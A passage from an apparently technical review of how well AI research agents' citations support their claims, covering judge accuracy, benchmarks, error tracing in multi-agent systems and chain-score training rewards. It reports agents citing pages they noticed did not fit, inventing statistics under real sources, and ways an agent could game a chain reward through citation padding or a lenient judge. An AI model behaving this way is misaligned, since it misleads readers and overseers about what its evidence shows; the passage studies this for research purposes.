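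A correct answer can also rest on a citation that only partly matches the question. One BrowseComp question describes a spy who accidentally blew their cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent found a page saying that an old acquaintance had recognized Alexander Ulanovsky in Shanghai. It noted the difference in its reasoning, wrote "but we can cite that", and cited the page. The final answer was correct, and Zhang and colleagues present the run as one that completely solved the question. A strict judge should mark that constraint as unsupported unless another cited page mentions the officers, while a lenient one might accept the Shanghai page as close enough.

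### How accurate the chain judge was

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the judge's decisions by hand for 10 runs, which contained 128 hidden entities and 164 constraints. The judge was right about 97.7% of the entities (three mistakes) and about the support for 95.1% of the constraints (eight mistakes).

These are good results for single decisions, but a chain score combines many of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten verdicts on support are all correct is

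$$0.951^{10} \approx 0.61$$

or about 60%. The reviewed runs had about 16 constraints each, and for 16 verdicts the chance is about 45%. Mistakes about names lower it further. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because one confusing page can cause several at once. In that case more scores would be free of errors, but the affected ones would contain more mistakes.

The connection step makes the judge's errors lower the score further. If the judge wrongly rejected 4.9% of supported constraints at random, it would accept an average of 95% of the constraints in the long Kingston answer, but the chain score would average only 80% because some rejections would cut off other constraints.

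The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because it was published without the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections, or the share of constraints that were really supported. On a different set of questions, the judge accepted about 78% of the constraints the same agent had fully named. If a similar share were truly supported in the reviewed runs, a judge that accepted everything would be about 78% accurate. The reviewers were also assessing decisions the judge had already made, and those decisions may have influenced them.

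*STAMP* reports a larger check, in which Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 runs and found that their judge, GPT-5.1, had assessed 96.04% of entities and 97.31% of relations correctly. If its verdicts on relations were independent, ten of them would all be correct about 76% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned evidence that a page implied but did not state. Both teams tested their judges on agents that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so neither check measures how accurate a judge is when an agent has learned to satisfy it.

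### How many constraints survive each step

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many constraints passed each step for three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent. The questions came from BrowseComp and had 10.1 constraints on average. The last column gives the connected constraints as a share of that total.

| Agent | Pages cited | Named | Supported | Connected | Share connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
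| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 45% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Trained on correct answers and the chain score | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 51% |

The first agent lost a similar number of constraints at each step. On average, it failed to name everything in 2.1 constraints, lacked support for another 1.8, and had support but no connection for 1.7. Some of the missing connections may be due to errors by the judge, since one wrong rejection can disconnect several constraints.

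The counts cover only questions that all three agents answered correctly with a context of 64,000 tokens (pieces of words). The first agent solved 12.2% of BrowseComp under that limit, so these questions make up at most about an eighth of the benchmark and are probably among the easier ones.

All the answers behind these averages were therefore correct, yet only about half or fewer of the constraints were connected. A checker who rejected every answer with a chain score below 50% would probably discard many correct ones. The table also can't show whether wrong answers score lower, because it includes only correct answers.

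*STAMP* provides a comparison that includes wrong answers, although it uses reference values for the hidden entities. Xu and colleagues grouped runs by the strongest evidence on their cited pages:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None for any target entity or relation | 18.0% |
| Support for at least one entity, but no verified relation | 30.8% |
| At least one verified relation between entities | 69.1% |

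Runs with a verified relation were far more likely to be correct, but 31% of them still ended in a wrong answer. Any one relation on the target list was enough, so the agent may have supported one step and failed at another. Among runs without cited evidence for any of the targets, almost one in five answers was correct.

### Checks during the run

The chain score is available only after the agent finishes, too late to stop an early mistake from misleading later steps. GraphRail, described earlier, can give feedback during a run. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) went further and trained a separate model to check every reasoning step before the agent could build on it.

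In this set-up, a language model answers a multi-hop question from ten supplied passages and writes its reasoning one triple at a time. The verifier first checks the structure for loops and disconnected steps. It then checks whether the passages contain each triple's entities and relation, whether the relation is correct, and finally whether a sequence of valid steps reaches the right answer. If a step fails, the verifier returns an explanation and a suggested correction, and the model can try again up to three times.

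Across five open models and three datasets, average accuracy was 76.7% without checks and 85.6% with the verifier. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy was 75.2%, slightly lower than without checks. The suggested corrections helped more than the explanations. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.9% with explanations alone and 85.4% with suggestions alone, the same as with both together. The models did not always follow the advice and sometimes repeated a mistake that the verifier had correctly identified.

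Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% in a smaller test of 100 questions per dataset, but fell from 82% to 80% on MuSiQue.

These conditions are easier than web research. The supplied passages contained the necessary evidence, and Kwon and colleagues had removed questions if their program could not find a complete path to the answer, including 14% of the MuSiQue validation set. They also ran a test with one necessary passage missing. When the verifier detected the missing evidence and wrote a search query to find it, accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 44.9% without the search. *Argus* (2026) applies a similar idea to deep research. Some agents search while another maintains a graph of claims and evidence and starts new searches for claims that still lack support.

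Another approach checks the evidence with a program instead of a judge model. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) require the agent to attach a certificate to its final answer and to every search after the first. Each certificate names a source, quotes a sentence from it and states the target, which is the name the agent took from that sentence. The program checks that the sentence appears in the source and that the target matches the agent's next search or final answer.

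In one example, the question is which 2014 American animated film features a song recorded by the British singer Leah McFall. After a first search, the agent searches for "The Book of Life Leah McFall". Its certificate for this search quotes a sentence from a passage about one of McFall's songs. According to that sentence, the song also featured in "The Book of Life". The agent then submits the film's title with a certificate that quotes the same sentence, and all the checks pass.

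Fixed rules like these need little computation and give the same result every time, but they test much less than a judge does. In the example, neither certificate covers the film's year, nationality or the fact that it is animated, although the first search also returned a passage about the film. The rules also do not test what a quotation means, so the earlier sentence about old guidebooks would pass as a certificate for the answer "Bonn". Xu, Pei and colleagues accept this limit and state that passing a local check does not establish that the final answer is correct.

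Checks during a run also make the final check less independent. If an agent keeps revising its steps until a verifier accepts them, the same verifier will usually accept the finished chain, including any mistakes it tends to overlook. A different verifier should therefore check the finished answer, or a person should read a sample of the cited pages.

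## How often current systems cite wrongly and where the errors arise

In tests published since mid-2025, research agents usually linked to real pages on the right subject, but many of those pages did not support the claims. The proportion varies between tests. For Perplexity's research agent, one test from the summer of 2025 found that 90% of citations supported their claims, while another from the same summer found 58%.

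### Fourteen models on one test

Onweller and colleagues published the widest comparison in May 2026 and report using 130 research queries from two benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The table lists their results in order of support. Its second column gives the share of queries for which the model produced a report with usable citations.

| Model | Cited reports | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
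|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
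| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5 on support, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, came second.

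The sample may be smaller than it appears. All 14 figures in the second column are multiples of one thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, cannot come from 130 queries. If each model answered only 30 queries, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A true claim fails if the page omits it or leaves it uncertain, so GPT-5.4's score does not mean that half of its claims are false. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026), a later benchmark, must give separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Evidence from other pages cannot count toward the first verdict.

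The support test applies one closing link to several sentences and scores each page separately, which probably lowers the scores. Shortened pages are a less likely cause, because a length limit is described only for the relevance test. The judge's mistakes also affect the scores by an unknown amount, because Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions without publishing error rates.

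### More searching, less support

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls that two of the models could make. At every setting, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic, but support fell.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
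| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, since a model that collects more passages has more chances to mix them up. That is plausible, but the reports probably changed too. An agent with two tool calls can do little more than restate a page or two, while one with 150 can write a long report full of comparisons and conclusions, which are harder to support with a single page.

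The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The paper does not give the number of citations at each setting, and an agent that makes two tool calls can't cite many pages. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline happens between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest happens at the last setting. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in the main comparison (47.7%) than at any setting of 10 or more calls, so the queries or instructions may have differed. Even so, the results give no reason to check a report less carefully because it cites many sources.

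### The same products on different tests

Three other benchmarks have tested the research agents that companies sell to the public. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, used 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A judge model extracts each statement that has a link, merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page, and decides whether the page supports each one. Citation accuracy is the average share of supported statements per report. A later version of the paper, as summarized in Paper Notes' *DeepResearch Bench*, gives the formula

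$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

where T is the set of tasks, N<sub>u,t</sub> is the number of distinct pairs of statement and link in the report on task t, and N<sub>s,t</sub> is the number of those pairs in which the page supports the statement.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, ran 303 questions through the public websites of several companies and dated their results to 27 August 2025. They split each answer into statements and test every statement against every source the answer lists, whether or not the statement cites it. This produces two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. Grid C has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source, and grid S has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement. Two of their measures compare the grids:

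$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum C}, \qquad \text{Citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum S}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the grids cell by cell, which leaves a 1 only where a citation is correct. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and there are ten places where a source supports a statement. Accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. A third measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.

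For *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks, and a judge decides whether a report meets each one. About five criteria per task concern citations, mostly whether the report cites primary documents. A citation score of 65% therefore means that the report earned 65% of the available citation points, and is weak evidence of what share of its citations support their claims.

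| Research agent | Du and colleagues, June 2025: citation accuracy | Venkit and colleagues, August 2025: citation accuracy | Venkit and colleagues, August 2025: unsupported statements | *DRACO*, February 2026: citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 97.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 12.5% | 45.8% |

OpenAI's agent comes last in two of these tests and first in the other. It ran on GPT-5 in August 2025 and on the older o3 model in the *DRACO* test, but some of the August figures also look wrong. For three of the seven systems in the August table, including OpenAI's, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, although the two measure different things. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about six citations, three or four of them correct,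 and about seven relevant statements, almost none of which had support, so the correct citations would have to belong almost entirely to statements the judge considered irrelevant. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text. I would therefore not use these results to rank the products.

Venkit and colleagues also measured one-sidedness, which citation checks don't detect because a report can support every sentence and still leave out the other side of a debate. Of their questions, 168 were about debated subjects and leaned to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the question's premise. By this standard, 55% of the answers from OpenAI's agent and 95% of those from Microsoft's Copilot were one-sided.

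### Why the figures disagree

The tests measure different things. Du and colleagues count only statements that have a link, so an agent isn't penalized for leaving a claim uncited. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had judges look for claims without proper citations. OpenAI's o3 agent scored 30.9 out of 100 on this measure, the lowest of 17 systems, because it left many key statements uncited. An agent can therefore do well on the first test and poorly on the second if its citations are good but too few.

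Wang and colleagues also give the number of citation errors per report instead of a rate. On market analysis tasks, GPT-5 with web search averaged 65 errors: 44 unsupported claims, 11 dead links and 10 irrelevant pages. Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, averaged 92, including 68 unsupported claims. On broader information searches, the two systems averaged 19 and 30 errors. These counts indicate how much there is to correct, but not how reliable a typical citation is, because a longer report has more room for errors. A claim with five unhelpful sources also counts as five errors, while an irrelevant page counts once however many claims cite it.

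The size of the claims being judged also affects the score. The made-up answer about the Spree, used earlier to explain citation precision, had eight citations and a precision of 75%. If a judge scores each pair of claim and page separately, the score drops to 50%. Only four of the eight pairs pass, because none of the three pages cited for the river's course supports the whole claim. If the judge first splits that claim into its three facts and tests each fact against all three pages, 8 of 14 pairs pass and the score is 57%.

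The averaging method can have a larger effect. Suppose a short report has 9 supported citations out of 10 and a long one has 30 out of 90. The formula Du and colleagues use weights the two reports equally and gives 62%, whereas pooling all 100 citations gives 39%.

Tests also differ in how they treat unreadable pages. Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the pages and left them out. If 70% of the remaining citations were correct, counting the unreadable ones as failures would lower the score to about 60%. Under the instructions in *CompareDR*, the judge can give a separate verdict for insufficient material and should not treat a failed download as a contradiction.

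Changing the judge model can shift every score. In the *DRACO* test, Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable, and the top four systems kept their places, but Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 agent swapped theirs. Sonnet 4.5 scored the two plain Claude models 10 and 12 points higher than Gemini did, and OpenAI's two agents slightly lower, so it may favour models from its own developer.

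This makes public leaderboards hard to interpret. In June 2026, Steel.dev listed *DRACO* scores of 73.2% for MiniMax M3 and 65.3% for Claude Fable 5. MiniMax had tested its own model, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The Fable 5 score came from another company, which used a stricter judge and 93 of the 100 tasks.

The same measure can give different results for what appears to be the same system. Open Deep Research running on GPT-5 had a citation accuracy of 32.9% in the later version of *DeepResearch Bench*, but Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report 46.8% on that benchmark's citation test in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*.

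### Newer models

All the support rates above come from models released before July 2026. Studies from later in the year measure related skills and suggest that models have become much better at producing real references than at describing their contents.

In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation directly to 97.9% of its claims, Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 100%, compared with 34.4% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. A matching quotation may still not support the claim.

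*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) shows that research agents can cite real papers and still report inaccurate data. The agents had to find papers on how calcium binds to other molecules and extract the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 invented no references in five runs each. But judged against an expert's table, Opus 4.8's extracted data was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-5.5's 37.1%. Opus 4.8 also found only 54% of the expert's references on average (37% to 74% across runs).

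The most recent evidence comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026), which tested whether six systems could tell if a research question was still open. When the systems received a set of papers and described one as a near match for the question, independent checks rejected the description in 26 of 38 cases (68%, with a very wide interval of 38% to 100%). When the systems checked these descriptions themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones, so a second check by the same model would have caught most of the errors but lost a few good citations.

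### Which agent makes the mistake

A low score for a finished report does not show what went wrong during the run. Yu and colleagues examined 100 runs from each of two research agents with similar citation scores, 47% and 41%. A judge found conclusions unsupported by the retrieved evidence 25 times in the first agent's runs and 80 times in the second's.

In August 2026, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues published a method for tracing errors to their origin (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*). They studied three open-source systems that divide the work among several agents. A searcher retrieves pages and extracts or summarizes their contents, a researcher turns this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Some systems also have a planner, or a reporter that drafts the chapters.

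The method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that this agent received. A judge model applies four tests in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the material support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination. One orchestrator described a Japanese survey about food safety and added conclusions that its notes did not contain. Some of them did appear on the cited page, so the model may have known them from training.
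2. Does the material still support the sentence after the judge removes everything without a citation? If not, the error is uncited input reliance. For example, an orchestrator took an explanation of investment software from a note that cited nothing for it.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the error is uncited output. One orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the link.
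4. Do the sentence's citations cover all the material it needs? If not, the error is insufficient citations. A researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but cited only a press release that did not give the percentage.

Hirsch and colleagues applied these tests to up to 10 sentences per agent on each of 20 queries from DeepResearch Bench. The table gives the share of sentences or excerpts with an error.

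| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarize one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Write or edit the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The planner in AI-Q, which Nvidia developed, had an error rate of 22.0%.

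Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, while most agents that merged several pages made many. This is consistent with Onweller and colleagues' finding that support declined with more searching. However, the agents ran on different models, so the comparison isn't controlled. A commercial search service wrote AI-Q's summaries of several pages, while GPT-5 nano wrote MS-Agent's summaries of single pages.

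### Tracing errors back from the report

Many faulty notes never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from the finished reports. For each sentence that its citations didn't support, they first checked whether the orchestrator had represented its material correctly. If it had, they traced the material back to the agent that wrote it and repeated the check.

Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. About 200 of the 236 errors in AI-Q's final reports (84.7%) arose at the orchestrator, compared with 52.6% of the errors in MS-Agent's and 100% in TrajectoryKit's.

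The systems made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes and 30% were hallucinations. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open. A developer could fix that without improving the model. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source.

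I think the 84.7% figure overstates the orchestrator's fault. The method works backward from the end and attributes each error to the first failing agent it reaches. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the link, the error counts against the orchestrator. The same happens when the orchestrator uses a note that the researcher left uncited.

Some errors passed through later agents unnoticed. In one AI-Q run, the search service summarized articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data that none of the articles mentioned. The researcher copied the commitment into its notes with links to the articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report. Both agents passed their own tests because each had correctly represented the material it received. In another run, a researcher invented a scheduling feature for Google's cloud software,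 including commands for it, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about scheduling and kept the link, which made the invention harder to spot.

The tracing method makes mistakes too. Human annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the method gave the same label for 76% of them.

### Two attempted fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then made two separate changes to AI-Q and tested each on 50 queries. The first replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the pages they cited, so the orchestrator read the system's most reliable material instead of its least reliable. The second added one instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The table gives the results with standard errors.

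| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without making the reports worse, but with standard errors this large, chance could produce a gain of that size. The gain in precision from using excerpts is somewhat more convincing. All three versions answered the same queries, so comparing them query by query could give a clearer result.

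The added instruction also changed the kind of mistake the orchestrator made. Uncited sentences fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but citation mistakes overall fell only from 70% to 60%. By a rough estimate from these shares and the recall figures, uncited sentences fell from 14% to 3% of all sentences that needed a citation, while the orchestrator's other citation mistakes rose from 7% to 11%. In some cases, the model seems to have followed the instruction by adding a link that did not cover the sentence.

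## Using the chain score as a training reward

When the chain score is used as a training reward, the agent learns to do more of whatever raises it. This can make its research more thorough, but the agent can also make a habit of behavior that the score rewards by mistake.

### Why outcome reward teaches shortcuts

Developers usually train search agents with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Both answers to the Kingston question from the previous sections would receive a 1, although one agent took a shortcut and the other identified every hidden entity. The extra work would not increase the second agent's reward, and it could lead to a reward of 0, which Zhang and colleagues give to any run that exceeds its limit on text or tool calls.

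The training uses group-relative reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each question several times, here eight. A program compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the above-average attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.

The size of the push is called the advantage. For attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards R, it is

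$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Everything the agent wrote during an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess in a correct attempt as strongly as the sound steps around it.

At the start of training, agents made fewer tool calls as they learned to stay within the limits. Under outcome reward, the number of calls then rose slightly and fell again, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a drift towards shortcuts. Under their own reward, the number of calls kept rising after the initial drop.

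Shortcuts do more harm on harder questions. One agent trained only on outcomes attempted the BrowseComp question about two married spies. The question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom one of the spies helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent had identified neither spy. It answered "American" instead of the correct "Australian", named the novelist David Ignatius and cited a page confirming that Ignatius is American.

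### The mixed reward

Zhang and colleagues combine the outcome reward O with the chain score C:

$$R_i = (1 - \alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\,O_i\,\hat{C}_i, \qquad \hat{C}_i = \frac{C_i}{\max_j C_j}$$

The normalized score Ĉ is the attempt's chain score divided by the best in its group. The weight α sets how much the chain score counts and is 0.3 in the main experiments. The table gives the rewards for three attempts at the Kingston question, assuming 9/9 is the best score in the group.

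| Attempt | Outcome reward alone | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, chain score 2/9 | 1 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/9 ≈ 0.77 |
| Correct answer, chain score 9/9 | 1 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 |
| Wrong answer, any chain score | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer earns at least 0.7, so even a shortcut beats every wrong answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the small gap between rewards of 0.77 and 1. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four are shortcuts with a chain score of 2/9 and four are complete answers with 9/9. Under outcome reward, every attempt has an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from the question. Under the mixed reward, the complete answers have an advantage of +1 and the shortcuts −1, so training discourages the shortcut even though it gave the right answer. Any α above zero produces the same advantages here, and its exact value matters only when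 the group also contains wrong answers.

Dividing by the group's best score has a drawback. If all eight attempts take the same shortcut and score 2/9, each gets the full reward of 1. The agent can learn to build a fuller chain only from questions where at least one attempt scored higher than the rest.

### Results on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The models first learned to search by imitating 832 successful runs by a larger model, GLM-4.6. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on 2,234 synthetic multi-hop questions, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

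The tests were BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and the text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the agents could use 128,000 tokens, twice the limit in training. "Entity matching" is E-GRPO, which gives wrong answers partial credit for naming the right intermediate entities.

| Model and reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
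|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| 4B, outcome reward | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| 4B, entity matching | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 30.5 |
| 4B, mixed reward | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 30B, outcome reward | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 37.0 |
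| 30B, entity matching | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 38.4 |
| 30B, mixed reward | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 43.0 |

The mixed reward beat the outcome reward by an average of 8.0 points for the small model and 6.0 for the large one. With the training limit of 64,000 tokens, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points.

Outcome reward improved both models at a limit of 64,000 tokens, but at 128,000 they scored slightly worse on average than before reinforcement learning. Doubling the limit added only about 1 point for agents trained on outcome reward, compared with 4 to 5 points for agents trained on the mixed reward. This fits the idea that outcome reward had taught the agents to stop early.

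Zhang and colleagues then varied the reward for the small model, again testing it with 128,000 tokens.

| Reward for the 4B model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (outcome reward) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| α = 0.3, without the naming step | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
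| α = 0.3, without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| α = 0.3, chain reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

A weight of 0.3 gave the best result on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger weight distracts the agent from finding the correct answer. They ran this comparison on the same benchmarks as the main test, so if they used it to choose 0.3, the main results may be slightly inflated.

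Removing the naming step lowered the BrowseComp score by only one point. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a difference that small could be chance, but scores also fell on the other three benchmarks. The connection check mattered more, since without it agents learned to collect entities that met individual constraints but were unrelated to the answer.

The worst version gave chain reward to wrong answers as well. Suppose five of the eight attempts at a hard question exceed the length limit and score 0, while the other three give wrong answers but score between 0.15 and 0.3 for their chains. Those three score above the average for the eight attempts, so training makes their wrong answers more likely. Under the normal mixed reward, all eight would score 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the question. According to Zhang and colleagues, groups with few correct answers or many overlong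 runs are common early in training.

### What the results leave open

All these scores measure whether the final answer is correct. The direct evidence about citations is the constraint count given earlier, where the large agent connected more constraints after training with the mixed reward than with the outcome reward.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on the open-ended tasks in DeepResearch Bench, where a judge model scored each report for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it followed instructions. The large model scored 42.0 with the mixed reward and 39.3 with the outcome reward, while the small model scored 37.5 and 34.8. This suggests that training on short factual questions also helps an agent write reports. But they did not report results for the benchmark's separate test of citation accuracy, so the higher-scoring reports could still contain the same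 share of unsupported claims.

The agents also score far below current systems on BrowseComp. The better of the two reaches 24.8%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's October ranking put a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents first, at 92.2%.

Size explains only part of this gap. The same ranking lists AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, at 84.0%, though it could take up to 1,500 turns per question. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Agentic Search on BrowseComp* lists two models with 4 billion parameters at 27.5% and 24.1%, compared with 17.5% for the one trained on the mixed reward. These systems differ in their training data, tools and starting models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the reward itself. But the gains were measured in agents that fail most BrowseComp questions.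 A model that already answers nine in ten has much less room to improve.

A chain reward might still help a strong model cite better. Such a model will often get all eight attempts right, and outcome reward then gives no training signal because every attempt scores the same. The mixed reward can still favour the best-supported answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test this on a strong model.

### How an agent could game the chain reward

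Once the chain score affects training, an agent can also raise it in ways that don't help the reader. The simplest way is to cite everything it retrieved, because an extra link can add support but never lowers the score. The 20-link limit caps this padding but does not penalize it. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on the mixed reward cited only about four pages per answer, so it does not seem to have learned to do this.

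The connection check makes it harder to earn credit for isolated facts, but an agent could still benefit from a lenient judge. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct and each satisfies 5 of 10 constraints, but the judge wrongly credits one attempt with a sixth. That attempt earns 1 and the others earn 0.95. After division by the standard deviation, the judge's mistake gives that attempt an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had been the only correct answer of the eight.

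The judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of questions, but its consistent mistakes do not. If it regularly accepts pages that almost match a constraint, the agent can learn to settle for near matches. The agent that cited the Shanghai page for the spy question, after noticing that the page did not quite fit, had gone through this training. One case is not enough to establish that the reward caused this behaviour, but a lenient judge would encourage it.

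Training can also make the judge's measured accuracy out of date, because the agent may produce more of the answers that the judge gets wrong. A developer should therefore measure the judge's accuracy again on the trained agent's answers, using people or a different judge that wasn't used in training.

### Penalizing redundant citations and rewarding abstention

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that penalizes unnecessary citations. It uses the term "citation hacking" for an agent citing every document it retrieved to cover as much evidence as possible. The judge receives the correct answer and a list of the facts needed to reach it. It counts how many of these facts the cited documents contain, then rates what share of the citations are redundant or irrelevant. The penalty is 0 if none are, 0.25 if less than a quarter are, 0.5 if up to half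 are and 1 if more than half are.

The advantage of an attempt combines three parts:

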